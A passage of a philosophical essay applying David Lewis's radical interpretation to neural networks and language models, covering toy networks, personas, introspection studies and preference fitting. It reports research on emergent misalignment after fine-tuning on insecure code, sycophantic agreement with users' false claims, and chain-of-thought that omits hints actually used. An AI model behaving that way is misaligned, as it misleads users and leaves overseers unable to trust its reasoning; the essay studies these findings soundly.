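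Lewis holds that someone is in pain if he is in the state that plays the pain role in the appropriate population. He lists four considerations for choosing the population. It should perhaps be us, since the concept is ours. The sufferer should belong to it, he should preferably not be exceptional in it, and it should be a natural kind, such as a species. Humanity meets all four for the madman except that he is exceptional in it, and the Martian species meets all four for the Martian except that it is not ours. A mad Martian is harder, because his species is not ours and he is exceptional in it. We could ignore those two considerations, but then mammals would be as good a choice for Karl's population as human beings.

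For beliefs and desires, the interpreter needs a *scheme*, a rule that assigns attitudes to any member of the kind on the basis of its momentary physical state. The correct scheme does best overall, across individuals and times, for actual members and for some members as they might have been. Lewis presents this as a compromise between the intuition that a mental state can sometimes fail to play its usual role and the intuition that Karl's beliefs are his own business and shouldn't depend on what goes on in other people. Lewis accepts a little dependence on others, which is limited because most cases can't be exceptional.

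Karl belongs to both broader and narrower kinds, and Lewis also admits that it may be unclear which of them should count as *his* kind. If different choices assign Karl conflicting attitudes, that is a further source of indeterminacy. In a footnote, Lewis allows that human brains might turn out to differ so much that Karl's kind contains only Karl and his counterparts, meaning Karl as he might have been. The individual version of the problem would then be nearly right, but only because human brains differ so much.

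### A flipped copy of the door network

Suppose a factory installs the door network's weights in a thousand devices, and in one of them a fault reverses the sign of the output weights on h. That device scores Right as −h − 2 and Left as h − 2. When both lamps point right, h is 3 as usual, but Right scores −5 and Left scores 1, so the device goes left. It goes right when both lamps point left, and stays when they disagree.

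Taken alone, the flipped copy has two obvious readings. It may trust the lamps and want the empty door, so it has a credence of 8/9 that the coin is on the right and goes left to avoid it. Or it may distrust the lamps and want the coin, so it has a credence of 8/9 that the coin is on the left. Both readings make going left the best act here, and both fit the copy's behavior on all four inputs.

Suppose the flipped copy is one of a thousand devices, and the interpreter has settled on the coin-seeking reading for the other 999. In those devices, h = 3 is the state of being fairly sure that the coin is on the right and wanting the coin. The flipped copy is also in that state, so it has the same belief and desire. Given that belief and desire, going left has an expected utility of only 0.11, and the copy goes left because it is defective.

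This verdict is no more certain than the interpretation of the other 999 devices. If they distrust the lamps and want the empty door, the flipped copy does too, and its going left is still a mistake, but for a different reason. Interpreting by kind extends an interpretation to unusual members but doesn't help choose one for the usual members.

The comparison with the calculator also has a weak point. A 58C can hold many different numbers in register 17, so an engineer can find out which hardware state goes with which number. The 999 normal devices always have the same desire, so comparing them can't show which of their parts is the desire. If the desire is in the output weights, the flipped copy doesn't share it. The copy would then have the normal belief that the coin is on the right and an abnormal desire for the empty door, and it would be acting sensibly. Lewis's scheme assigns attitudes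 to physical states, but it leaves open whether a network's momentary state includes its weights or only its activations. If it includes the weights, no normal device is ever in the flipped copy's state.

What is typical can also change when devices are copied. Suppose a technician backs up the faulty device and installs the backup in 5,000 new ones. Most devices now go left when both lamps point right. The best scheme overall might then pair h = 3 with wanting the empty door. On that scheme, the 999 original devices would want the empty door and go right by mistake, although nothing in them has changed. Lewis could reply that the scheme also has to cover devices that might have existed, but he doesn't say how to weigh those against the actual ones. Counting each set of weights once doesn't help either, because normal and flipped would then tie.

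### Candidate kinds for a trained network

Karl belongs to a species, but a network belongs to many groups, none of them obviously the right one. The kind might be exact copies of the network, the *checkpoints* of one training run (versions of the weights saved during training), or the network's *fine-tuned* descendants, which result from training it further on narrower data. It might also be all networks with the same architecture, or all networks trained on the same objective.

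| Kind | What h = 3 typically does | Verdict on the flipped copy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of its own weights | Makes the device go left | Normal: wants the empty door or distrusts the lamps |
| Checkpoints of the original run | Makes the device go right, once training has settled | Defective: wants the coin |
| Fine-tuned descendants of the original | Depends on the further training | Defective if most descendants still go right |
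| Same architecture | Nothing in particular | None, unless we interpret it alone |
| Same training objective | Makes half of them go right and half go left | Exceptional, but the fault could be in its belief or its act |

Comparing a network with its exact copies can never reveal a defect, because they all do what it does. Comparing it with its checkpoints can reveal one, if we count the faulty device as a late stage of the training run, but whether it counts as defective then depends on how often the engineers saved the weights. If most of the saved versions came from the first few minutes of training, h = 3 may have had no settled effect in most of them.

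Fine-tuning makes a network's history relevant to how we interpret it. Suppose an engineer had deliberately produced the same flipped weights as the fault, by retraining the network for a house where the lamps mislead. A scheme based on other descendants of the original network, all retrained for such houses, would not count it as defective. If the retraining examples are its evidence, it has learned to distrust the lamps and still wants the coin. The faulty device has the same weights but never had that retraining.

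The architecture is too broad a kind, since it includes networks with any weights. Everything trained on the same objective is a more promising kind, because nearly all its members would go where both lamps point. But another run, from different random starting weights, could end with h = −2a − b and the signs of the output weights reversed to match. This mirror-image network does the same as the original on every input, because the two sign reversals cancel. If the starting weights are as likely to be positive as negative, training produces the two versions equally often.

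The flipped copy shares its input weights with the original and its output weights with the mirror image. If we interpret it by comparison with the original, it believes that the coin is on the right and then goes the wrong way. If we interpret it by comparison with the mirror image, it is in the state that goes with both lamps pointing left, so it believes that the coin is on the left and sensibly goes there. The original and the mirror image are both normal members of the same kind, and nothing about the kind favors either comparison.

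Lewis's faulty calculator "still is a 58C" although it doesn't work like one, presumably because of where it came from. By the same test, the flipped copy would be a defective member of the same kind as the 999 devices that received their weights from the same file. That is a reasonable answer for a factory fault, but it is less helpful when engineers keep altering a network on purpose, as they do with language models.

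### Before and after fine-tuning

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews research that bears on whether a fine-tuned model still belongs to the same kind as its ancestor. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then expressed hostility to humans and gave violent advice when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

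Miles Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared such a model's internal features before and after the fine-tuning. The largest difference was along an activation direction that they associated with a toxic persona. Adding activation along this direction produced the misaligned behavior, and subtracting it suppressed the behavior.

Fine-tuning mainly makes the direction more active and seems to leave its effect much the same, whereas in the flipped copy the same activation has the opposite effect. So if the kind is the original model and its descendants, the fine-tuned model is in a state that goes with hostile behavior throughout the kind, rather than being a harmless assistant whose outputs come out wrong. If that state amounts to hostile aims in any of these models, it does so in the fine-tuned one.

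Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that models fine-tuned on bad medical advice and models fine-tuned on extreme sports had highly correlated directions for misalignment. Christina Lu and colleagues (2026) found a direction in three finished assistants that distinguishes the assistant from other characters. Adding it to the versions from before assistant training made them favor helpful human characters. These results make a family of networks descended from the same weights a better candidate for the kind than all networks trained on one objective, since networks from separate starting weights can use opposite signs for the same thing. But the studies cover few models, and a shared direction for a broad trait doesn't show that more specific beliefs and desires correspond to the same physical states throughout the family.

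### What plays Karl in a language model

With the door network, it was at least clear which system to interpret. A language model's weights may serve thousands of conversations at once, and the model can speak as different characters in each one. The weights, a single conversation, or a character could each take Karl's place as the system to be interpreted.

Chalmers considers several candidates for the thing we talk to in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). He wants it to be a unified system that processes what we type, produces the replies, and persists through the conversation. It should also appear to have coherent beliefs and desires, and actually have them. He rejects the model because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and because its behavior varies greatly between contexts. He rejects the hardware because one conversation may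 pass from a server in New York to one in Texas, and because a single chip handles many conversations.

That leaves the *virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, whatever the hardware. Chalmers thinks this is nearly right, but a company can switch models partway through a conversation without seeming to end the partnership. So he settles on the *thread*, a series of instances, each of which takes over the conversation so far from the one before. He compares this link to memory.

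Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance. As a model reads and writes, it stores activations for each piece of text and uses them later. A different model can't use them, so it has to process the whole transcript again with its own weights. They imagine switching models partway through the couplet that Claude had planned to end with "rabbit". The new model gets the words so far but not the plan, and it may end the line with "habit".

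Lewis's postscript supports Beckmann and Butlin on this point. A scheme assigns attitudes to the states of one kind of system, so a scheme for one model doesn't apply to a different model's activations. If the subject were a thread that ran through two models, it would therefore change kind mid-sentence.

Chalmers assigns threads only *quasi-beliefs* and *quasi-desires*, which a system has whenever we can interpret its behavior in terms of beliefs and desires. Like the generalized attitudes he grants a thermostat, they don't require a mind. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that a prompt to act as a villain immediately inverts a model's quasi-beliefs, so they describe a prediction about the context more than a state of mind.

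Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman choose a similar subject in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025) by a different route, which Beckmann and Butlin describe. They are interpretationists, who hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behavior well enough. They look for things whose behavior they can predict from a coherent and fairly simple set of attitudes, without dividing the system too finely. The model as a whole fails this test because no such set predicts what it does in every conversation, but single instances pass. We can predict much of what an instance does by supposing that it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, as its training encourages, and that it takes on whatever goals its prompt sets. Goldstein and Lederman call this account "HHH+0".

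Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain that interpretationism doesn't require attitudes to have particular inner correlates. Their test is therefore less demanding than Lewis's, which requires an inner state with a typical role. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that questions about representation primarily concern the language model, while questions about dispositions to act concern the chatbot built on it. Lewis can't separate the questions this way, because he assigns C and U together to one subject's total state.

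### Conversations as courses of evidence

Suppose a model starts with a credence of 0.5 that a candidate won an election and treats each user as 90% reliable. One user tells it that she won, and another tells it in a separate conversation that she lost. The model should then act on a credence of 0.9 in the first conversation and 0.1 in the second. A single subject that had heard both reports would have a credence of 0.5, which fits neither conversation. Both conversations fit if each is a separate subject with the same starting credences.

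Lewis's formula for fit also allows a role for the weights, since it covers every possible course of evidence. Karl goes through only one, but a network can go through many at once. On this view, the weights determine the starting credences and the desires, each conversation supplies evidence, and the conversations are the individuals of one kind.

The kind then makes little difference. Unless a chip fails, two conversations that run on the same weights and are in the same total state will give the same probabilities to every next word, so neither can be a madman in Lewis's sense. Only smaller parts of the state, such as activation along one direction, can have different effects in different conversations, because the rest of the state differs.

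A harder requirement is that one U should fit every conversation. A model seems to want different things when given a villain's prompt than when given an ordinary one. The interpreter can keep a single U by supposing that the model always wants to write whatever text its context calls for. This fits both cases, but almost any output will count as what the context called for, so it is close to the trick that fitted all 81 of the door network's possible input–output functions. Goldstein and Lederman's three values rule out more outputs, so they fail to fit when a conversation goes badly wrong.

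### Characters

Beckmann and Butlin argue that a character may be the better subject in such conversations. They use *persona* for a stable set of dispositions that a model returns to, such as the helpful assistant or the hostile character that emergent misalignment brings out. One of their two proposals is that a mind lasts as long as one persona stays active in a conversation. The other is that a mind consists of the mechanisms that produce a persona, so the same assistant is present in every conversation where those mechanisms operate.

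There is some evidence that desires and beliefs vary with the persona. Oscar Gilg and colleagues (2026) found a direction that indicates how much a model favors a task. When the model was the assistant, the direction was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. It became strongly active for phishing when the model took on an evil persona. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2026) found that a direction for whether a claim is true also depends on the persona. An interpreter who assigned one U to the whole conversation would have to explain why the preference direction's response to phishing changed with the persona.

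But not every character a model plays has beliefs of its own. Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues (2026) found that convincing role-play of historical figures left a model's representations of truth largely intact, while emergent misalignment changed them more broadly. So a model playing Charles Darwin is more like an actor than a new subject, and what it says in the role is poor evidence of what it believes.

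The best argument for keeping the conversation as the subject is that a new persona has access to everything stored under the old one. Beckmann and Butlin tested how much this matters by taking a model that had drifted into claiming to be conscious and editing only the activations stored from its own earlier replies. When each version was asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the edited one always called itself a language model. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and it used one model.

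Lewis can treat such a drift as a change of values in one subject, even though his simplified formula holds U fixed. People change what they want without becoming someone else. Beckmann and Butlin mention Phineas Gage, a railroad worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his brain, and whom we usually consider the same man before and after. They reply that bodily continuity matters in Gage's case but shouldn't in a language model's.

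If the system being interpreted is the conversation, its persona can still help determine which kind it belongs to. Suppose a model's activations stay in the range typical of the assistant while it writes something cruel. If the kind is assistant conversations, this one is a defective helper, like the 58C with the wrong wiring. If the kind is every conversation on those weights, that range may have no single typical effect, and the cruelty may be what the model wanted.

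## What a network's own statements add

The door network produces no sentences, but when a language model writes "I want to help you", Lewis's four principles about language apply. The sentence also seems to answer directly what the network wants, a question that weights, behavior and charity left open.

A model can write more sentences than anyone could list, so Generativity requires simple rules that build the truth conditions of its sentences from the meanings of words. The rules of English meet this requirement for a model that writes English. A scheme on which "coin" means a button in sentences of more than twenty words would be a poor one because it complicates the rules. The Triangle principle requires that the model's attitudes be the same whether expressed in its language or in ours. This is trivial if its language is English, but Lewis says that whether Karl's language is the same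 as ours is part of what we are trying to find out.

The Manifestation principle is harder to apply. Under it, the sentences Karl could be made to utter should normally express things he firmly believes, unless he has a reason for deception or secrecy. With the right prompt, a user can get a language model to write almost any sentence, and then its negation. Applying the principle to a model therefore requires deciding which prompts count as normal, which Lewis did not need to do for Karl.

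### The lion convention

Truthfulness connects attitudes to meanings through a convention between Karl and the people he talks to. Lewis's example is the word "Ionlay!", which is true if and only if a lion is present. Imagine a language model that watches a safari park through cameras and exchanges messages with the rangers. Lewis lists six attitudes that the convention requires, and the model would need all of them:

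1. *It wants not to send "Ionlay!" unless a lion is present.* Sending the word only when the cameras show a lion would be evidence of this desire. But according to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason, models frequently give in to a user's false claim even when they have the correct information internally. If a ranger insists that there is a lion, the model may agree, so a desire to agree may compete with the desire to be truthful.
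2. *It believes that the rangers want the same.* To predict the rangers' messages, the model must have learned that they send "Ionlay!" when there are lions. A belief about what the rangers want goes further than that.
3. *It comes to believe that a lion is present when a ranger sends the word.* This is easy to test, because the model should then tell visitors to stay in their cars.
4. *It believes that the rangers respond to the word in the same way.* It might show this by expecting them to close a gate after it sends a warning.
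5. *It believes that the rangers expect it to have these four attitudes, or at least that they don't expect the contrary.* Many people think that language models have no beliefs or desires. If the rangers think so and the model knows it, the model fails this condition.
6. *It believes that the rangers expect it to have the fifth attitude as well, or at least don't expect the contrary.* The list continues upward in the same way. Most people have no expectations at the higher levels, but rangers who think the model has no beliefs at all have a contrary expectation at every level.

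Oddly, under the fifth condition, a model that wrongly thought the rangers took it for a person could be party to the convention, but a better-informed model could not. One could repair this by requiring only that the rangers expect the model to send "Ionlay!" when there is a lion and not otherwise, which anyone who relies on the warnings expects. But a smoke alarm could almost take part in a practice like that, so meeting the repaired condition shows much less about the model's beliefs and desires.

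### Attitudes first or speech first

Suppose a model writes "I want to help you" and also tends to agree with users when they are wrong. On the speech-first method that Lewis reconstructs from Davidson, the interpreter would proceed as follows:

1. Use Charity to give the model, tentatively, roughly our beliefs and desires.
2. Unless these give it a reason to deceive, count "I want to help you" as something it believes, in its own words.
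3. Look for simple rules of meaning on which the model's beliefs are mostly reasonable by our lights. The sentence then probably means what it means in English, so the model believes that it wants to help.
4. Use Rationalization to work out its desires from all its behavior. Agreeing with mistaken users fits a desire for approval better than a desire to help.
5. Check whether these new desires would have changed the second step. They would, because a model that wants approval has a reason to write the sentence even if it is false. The interpreter has to go back and leave it out.

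Even on this method, the sentence no longer establishes what the model believes once the model's other behavior reveals a motive for deceit. Otherwise, the method still counts what the sentence says among the model's beliefs. But it infers the model's desires from behavior, so the model could be sincerely mistaken about what it wants. Lewis objects that the method uses Rationalization to test only the desires, not the beliefs.

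Lewis's attitude-first method initially treats a network's statement about itself as one more act to rationalize by attributing beliefs and desires. A desire to help could explain the statement, if users accept help more readily after reading it. So could a desire for approval, or a desire to write whatever a helpful assistant would write. The statement is equally good evidence for all three desires, so the interpreter has to choose among them using everything else the network does.

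We assign the sentence a meaning after settling what the model wants. Suppose the model wants approval and doesn't want to help. It then doesn't try to write "I want to help you" only when that is true, so Truthfulness doesn't directly fix the sentence's meaning. But Truthfulness can apply to thousands of other sentences in which the model uses "want" and "help", and Generativity extends the meanings of those words to this one. The sentence therefore means that the model wants to help, and it is false.

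### Inherited meaning and invented names

On another view, a model's sentences show nothing about its attitudes because all their meaning comes from people. Lederman and Mahowald call this *bibliotechnism*. It treats language models as a cultural technology, like the printing press, with no beliefs, desires or intentions.

Lederman and Mahowald begin their defense of the view with copying. If a page of a biography blows into a photocopier, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet because of its causal link to what the biographer wrote. A language model also writes new sentences, but it takes its words from human text, and it combines them intelligibly because its training text was intelligible. If it had been trained on gibberish, it would write gibberish. They think this is enough for a new sentence to inherit its meaning. The same sentence formed in sand by the wind would have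 no such connection to human text.

They then raise a problem for the view. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who had been involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though no one in the training text had used it for him. In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires intending to use it for a particular thing.

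Lederman and Mahowald consider four ways people could supply the missing intention. Human feedback during training might supply it, but they expect that models without such training could do the task too. The makers' intentions might supply it, but a team might have built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. The user might intend the name to refer, but a random process could have generated the prompt. Finally, the reader's interpretation might give the name its meaning, but then a frog that croaked something like "rain" before wet weather would also be speaking English.

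They conclude that invented names are some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, but they admit some sympathy for the reply that the names don't refer at all. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, offers a way to hold that models use words meaningfully without having mental states. A model can do this by depending on the existing language its words belong to. On Gareth Evans's account of naming, one of the theories he applies, models can use names but can't be producers in a naming practice, which would seem to rule out their introducing "Marion Starlight".

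If Grindrod is right, an interpreter could know what all of a model's sentences mean and still have no beliefs or desires to attribute to it. Lewis's order of work, which derives meanings from beliefs and desires, would then fail for models. If Lederman and Mahowald are right, the interpreter can infer that the model intends to refer to Robespierre, but a model with that intention might want to help the user, to win approval or many other things.

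### Whether models report their own states

A model's statements about itself would be more useful if they depended on the states they describe. In 2024 Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first one's behavior, which suggests that it used information the records lacked. But Song and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage for judgments about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. Models' judgments matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

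In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026; first released by Anthropic in 2025) changed models' internal states directly. To get a pattern for a concept, he recorded a model's activations for the request "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted the average activations for other words. He told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never claimed to detect one.

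The result depended on the wording of the question. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognized it.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's reply. When he asked about it, the model answered that the word was an accident. When he also injected the pattern for bread into the activations from before that reply, the model answered that it had intended the word. Its statement about its intention therefore depended on its earlier activations. Its second answer was wrong about where the word came from, since Lindsey had put it there.

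In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection test with 821 concepts in two large open models. Across the layers they tried, Qwen3-235B detected an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent trials but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model claimed a detection in the control trials. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time. They infer that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. Injections also led Qwen to make false claims about itself, such as reporting in 29% of trials at one setting that it felt as though it had hands.

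Some evidence suggests that reports carry content. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model's choice among nine concepts carried between 0.52 and 1.66 bits of information about which one the researchers had injected, out of the roughly 3.2 bits needed for perfect identification. Injection also shifted answers to unrelated, confusing questions by up to 25.8 percentage points, so part of the effect is a general disturbance.

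Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that a model is introspecting even when it correctly detects an injection. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model toward a concept, with no direct intervention on its activations. Four open models frequently classified these trials as injections, even when told to distinguish the two cases. Singh and colleagues also point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations were unusually large, and would be accurate without representing its own state as altered. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that influence whether a model reports an intervention and where it locates it. This supports a causal link between the model's state and its report, but the simple rule would have such a link too.

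Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared a model's answers with those of a linear probe. They altered the model's processing of one of nine sentences and asked it which one. Early in the training of a 32-billion-weight model, the probe picked the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of training, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The comparison favors the probe, which learned from labeled examples while the model had none. But an interpreter who has all the physical facts can use the probe, and would gain nothing from asking the model this question.

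These experiments also presuppose an interpretation. Lindsey counts "bread" as the right answer because the injected pattern came from text about bread. An interpreter who took both the pattern and the model's word "bread" to represent some other thing would give the model the same score. The tests can show that a statement depends on an inner state, but not what the statement or the state is about.

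### Whether written reasoning reflects the process

Many models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. It looks like a record of deliberation, so an interpreter might hope to learn the model's reasons from it.

Researchers often test this by adding a hint to the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and checking whether the model uses it and mentions it. Models trained to reason at length mentioned such hints less than 20% of the time in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). *Opening the Black Box* describes models that changed their answers when researchers reordered the multiple-choice options, then gave logical-sounding reasons that did not mention the reordering. It also describes models that corrected a mistake internally without correcting it in their written steps.

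Other tests change the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If none of these changes affects the answer, the model was not relying on the text. The results vary by task. According to the studies reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, but models can also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

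When a model does need the text, the text is part of its computation. Levy and colleagues (2025) suggest treating it as an "externalized computational state" rather than a message to a reader. For Lewis, the text would be part of the model's total state, and its content would depend on its causal role, as with any activation. A model could in principle use the words "the coin is on the right" to record that the coin is on the left.

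*Position* (2026) describes a test that is closer to Lewis's condition of fit. Researchers identify the factors given as decisive in a model's reasoning, change them in the prompt and check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If it does, the stated reasons were correct. But an interpreter who knew all the physical facts would know the test's result without reading the reasoning.

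### Giving the door network a printer

Suppose an engineer connects the door network's hidden unit to a printer that prints "The coin is on the right" when h is positive and "The coin is on the left" when h is negative. Since h = 2a + b, the printer always names the door that lamp a points to, even when the device stays put. Each reading can explain the printing by adding one desire, and Truthfulness then gives the printed sentences different meanings under different readings.

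| Reading | Added desire | What "The coin is on the right" then means |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-seeking | To print it only if the coin is on the right | The coin is on the right |
| Reversed | To print it only if the coin is on the left | The coin is on the left |
| Lamp-following | To print it only if lamp a points right | Lamp a points right |

The rules of meaning are about equally simple in all three cases, and the Triangle principle holds in each. Printing is also an act, so the permutation proof covers it. For a language model, the interpreter would also have to swap the model's beliefs about what its partners mean. Text alone can't rule out that swap, because the model would receive the same messages either way.

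The result changes if the interpreter holds the sentence's English meaning fixed and assumes that the network wants to print truths. The reversed reading fails because the network would be printing sentences to which it gives a credence of only 1/9 or 1/3. The reading on which lamp b is more reliable also fails, because the network would give the printed sentence a credence of only 2/5 when the lamps disagree.

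However, the interpreter needs a reason to hold English fixed. The engineer chose the printer's words, so they don't show what the network means. The case for holding English fixed is stronger with a language model that has learned English from a vast amount of text. If that text counts as the model's evidence, the model ought to believe that people mean what they do mean. But this argument relies on charity, and on the same view of evidence, charity had already excluded the reversed reading and the one that favors lamp b.

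The lamp-following reading still fits if the network writes English, because a network can print true sentences about a coin it doesn't want. A sentence such as "I want the coin" would count against this reading, but Lewis's Manifestation principle covers only beliefs. He thought there should be a companion principle for desires but did not see how to state it, a difficulty Piper also notes in the chapter *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation*.

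We usually take people's word for what they want unless they have a reason to lie, because what people say about their desires generally matches what they go on to do. A language model learns to write "I want to help you" from people who wrote such things, and would learn to write it regardless of what it wanted. The introspection experiments give little reason to presume that it is reporting a desire, because the detections are unreliable and the models often guess at the content. So a model's statements, like any other behavior, can rule out a desire when the rest of its behavior conflicts with them, but we can't use them to choose between two desires that explain everything else equally well. If the door network's printer produced "I want the coin" on every input, it would still do so after an engineer reversed the output weights and the device began to open the other door.

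## When no interpretation fits well

Several interpretations fit the door network perfectly, so the difficulty has been choosing among them. For a larger network, there may be no assignment of beliefs and desires that fits well. Lewis made it an empirical claim that nearly every human being has a system of beliefs and desires that "more or less" conforms to the common-sense principles, so even Karl could turn out to have none. We take this claim for granted because people have interpreted one another successfully for so long, but we have no comparable record with networks.

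### Near-enough rationality

Whether a subject has an interpretation depends on how strictly the principles apply. Elliott distinguishes ideal rationality, which we would like to achieve but usually don't, from near-enough rationality, which allows for error as long as someone is more rational than irrational overall. Lewis explains in his letters that people fall short of the ideal by taking shortcuts, because perfect conditionalization would require enormous amounts of memory and calculation.

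Lewis also distinguished two ways of being less than ideally rational. Anna might forget the dark sky by the time she leaves the house and go without her umbrella. Common sense expects such lapses, so they don't count against her having beliefs. But if expecting rain and hating to get wet regularly caused her to leave the umbrella at home, these states would not have the typical effects of such beliefs and desires, and we would doubt that we had identified them correctly.

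Lewis holds that if no states play the roles of belief and desire exactly, the words "belief" and "desire" refer to whichever states come closest, provided they come close enough. He never said how close they must come. Elliott explains that Lewis expected common-sense psychology to be fairly accurate in most actual cases, so borderline cases would rarely matter. That was reasonable when the actual cases were people and animals, but whole families of networks may be borderline cases.

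### Whether the door network is too simple

The door network satisfies Lewis's formula for fit without error, but so would a network with any of the 81 possible input–output functions, under some utility function. A better test is whether the network has states that play the rest of the common-sense role. Elliott describes that role as four causal links, and each has a counterpart in the network.

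| Link | Anna | Door network |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings cause an experience | A dark sky causes her to see one | The lamps set the inputs a and b |
| The experience changes beliefs | She comes to expect rain | The inputs set h |
| Beliefs and desires cause an intention | She decides to take the umbrella | h sets the three scores |
| The intention causes an act | She picks it up | The device opens a door |

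Anna's belief that it will rain also makes her close the windows, and her hatred of getting wet also makes her step around puddles. We can therefore separate the belief from the desire by looking at what each does when combined with other beliefs and desires. The door network's h only sets the scores. It never combines with a different desire, and it doesn't affect the next forward pass.

One could conclude that the network has no beliefs or desires, or that it has them but their contents are almost entirely indeterminate. Lewis's definition permits either answer because it doesn't say how well an interpretation must fit. The first answer seems better, because common sense credits people with beliefs to explain and predict what they do, and a list of four rows fully explains and predicts what this network does.

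A richer network is a better candidate for the role, but it also has many more opportunities to act inconsistently, so there may be no C and U that come close to fitting everything it does.

### One ranking for a language model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested part of this question in *Utility Engineering* by asking 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and the models had to answer "A" or "B". They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, which gave a probability of choosing each outcome.

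They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which gives each outcome x a normal distribution of utilities with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The predicted chance of choosing x over y is Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For example, if x has mean 1, y has mean 0, and both variances are 0.5, the chance is Φ(1), or about 84%.

Larger models gave more coherent answers. Among the largest, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in 25% of triples. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail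 to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the basic procedure with seven newer models and four subjects, including countries and policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and at least 88.9% in every case.

These results show that a single ranking can summarize a model's answers to one kind of question. But Lewis's U has to make sense of everything the subject does, after any evidence, and a ranking that fits the answers may fall far short of that. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its fitted rankings in behavioral experiments, and its subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap". Mazeika and colleagues also had a model answer as various politicians. The utilities fitted to its answers as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and at 0.13 with those for Donald Trump. The procedure therefore recovers utilities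 for whatever role the model is playing, and the utilities it recovers when the model is given no role may belong only to the default assistant.

### Rewording and order

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities they estimated depended on wording. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, relabeled the options, and placed the questions after long stretches of programming text. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. The correlations compare average utilities over many outcomes, so individual answers could still change.

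Others have found much less stability. Murray Shanahan and colleagues (2023) noted that slightly changing a question can make a model behave very differently. Goldstein and Levinstein cite this as potentially the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest in reply that each session might produce a new agent with its own goals, or that one hidden goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the varied behavior. The second reply is hard to test unless one says in advance what would please the user.

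Studies of what models do, rather than what they say they prefer, also find less coherence. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which tests choices between real tasks, cites work from the same year that found only moderate coherence in such choices. It also cites a study in which models largely agreed with one another in the values they stated but often behaved differently.

When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two options, it tended to choose the one labeled "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when it is forced to choose, so they average over both orders of the options, which improves the fit. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter condition. Two labels for the same alternative must have the same probability of being chosen, so a model that always says "A" violates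 it. Lewis's formula allows the interpretation of Mazeika and colleagues, because someone who is indifferent between two options can always take the one on the left without being irrational. But averaging removes an inconsistency before anyone measures consistency, so the better fit can't show that the model was indifferent.

### Several rankings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked whether random noise around one ranking could explain the inconsistencies that remain. If it could, a model that chooses x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time should choose x over z at least 80% of the time. They gave seven open models every pair from lists of 50 items, in four wordings and both orders. The models had to say which city is larger, which isotope has the longer half-life, which joke is funnier,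 or which person a runaway car should hit.

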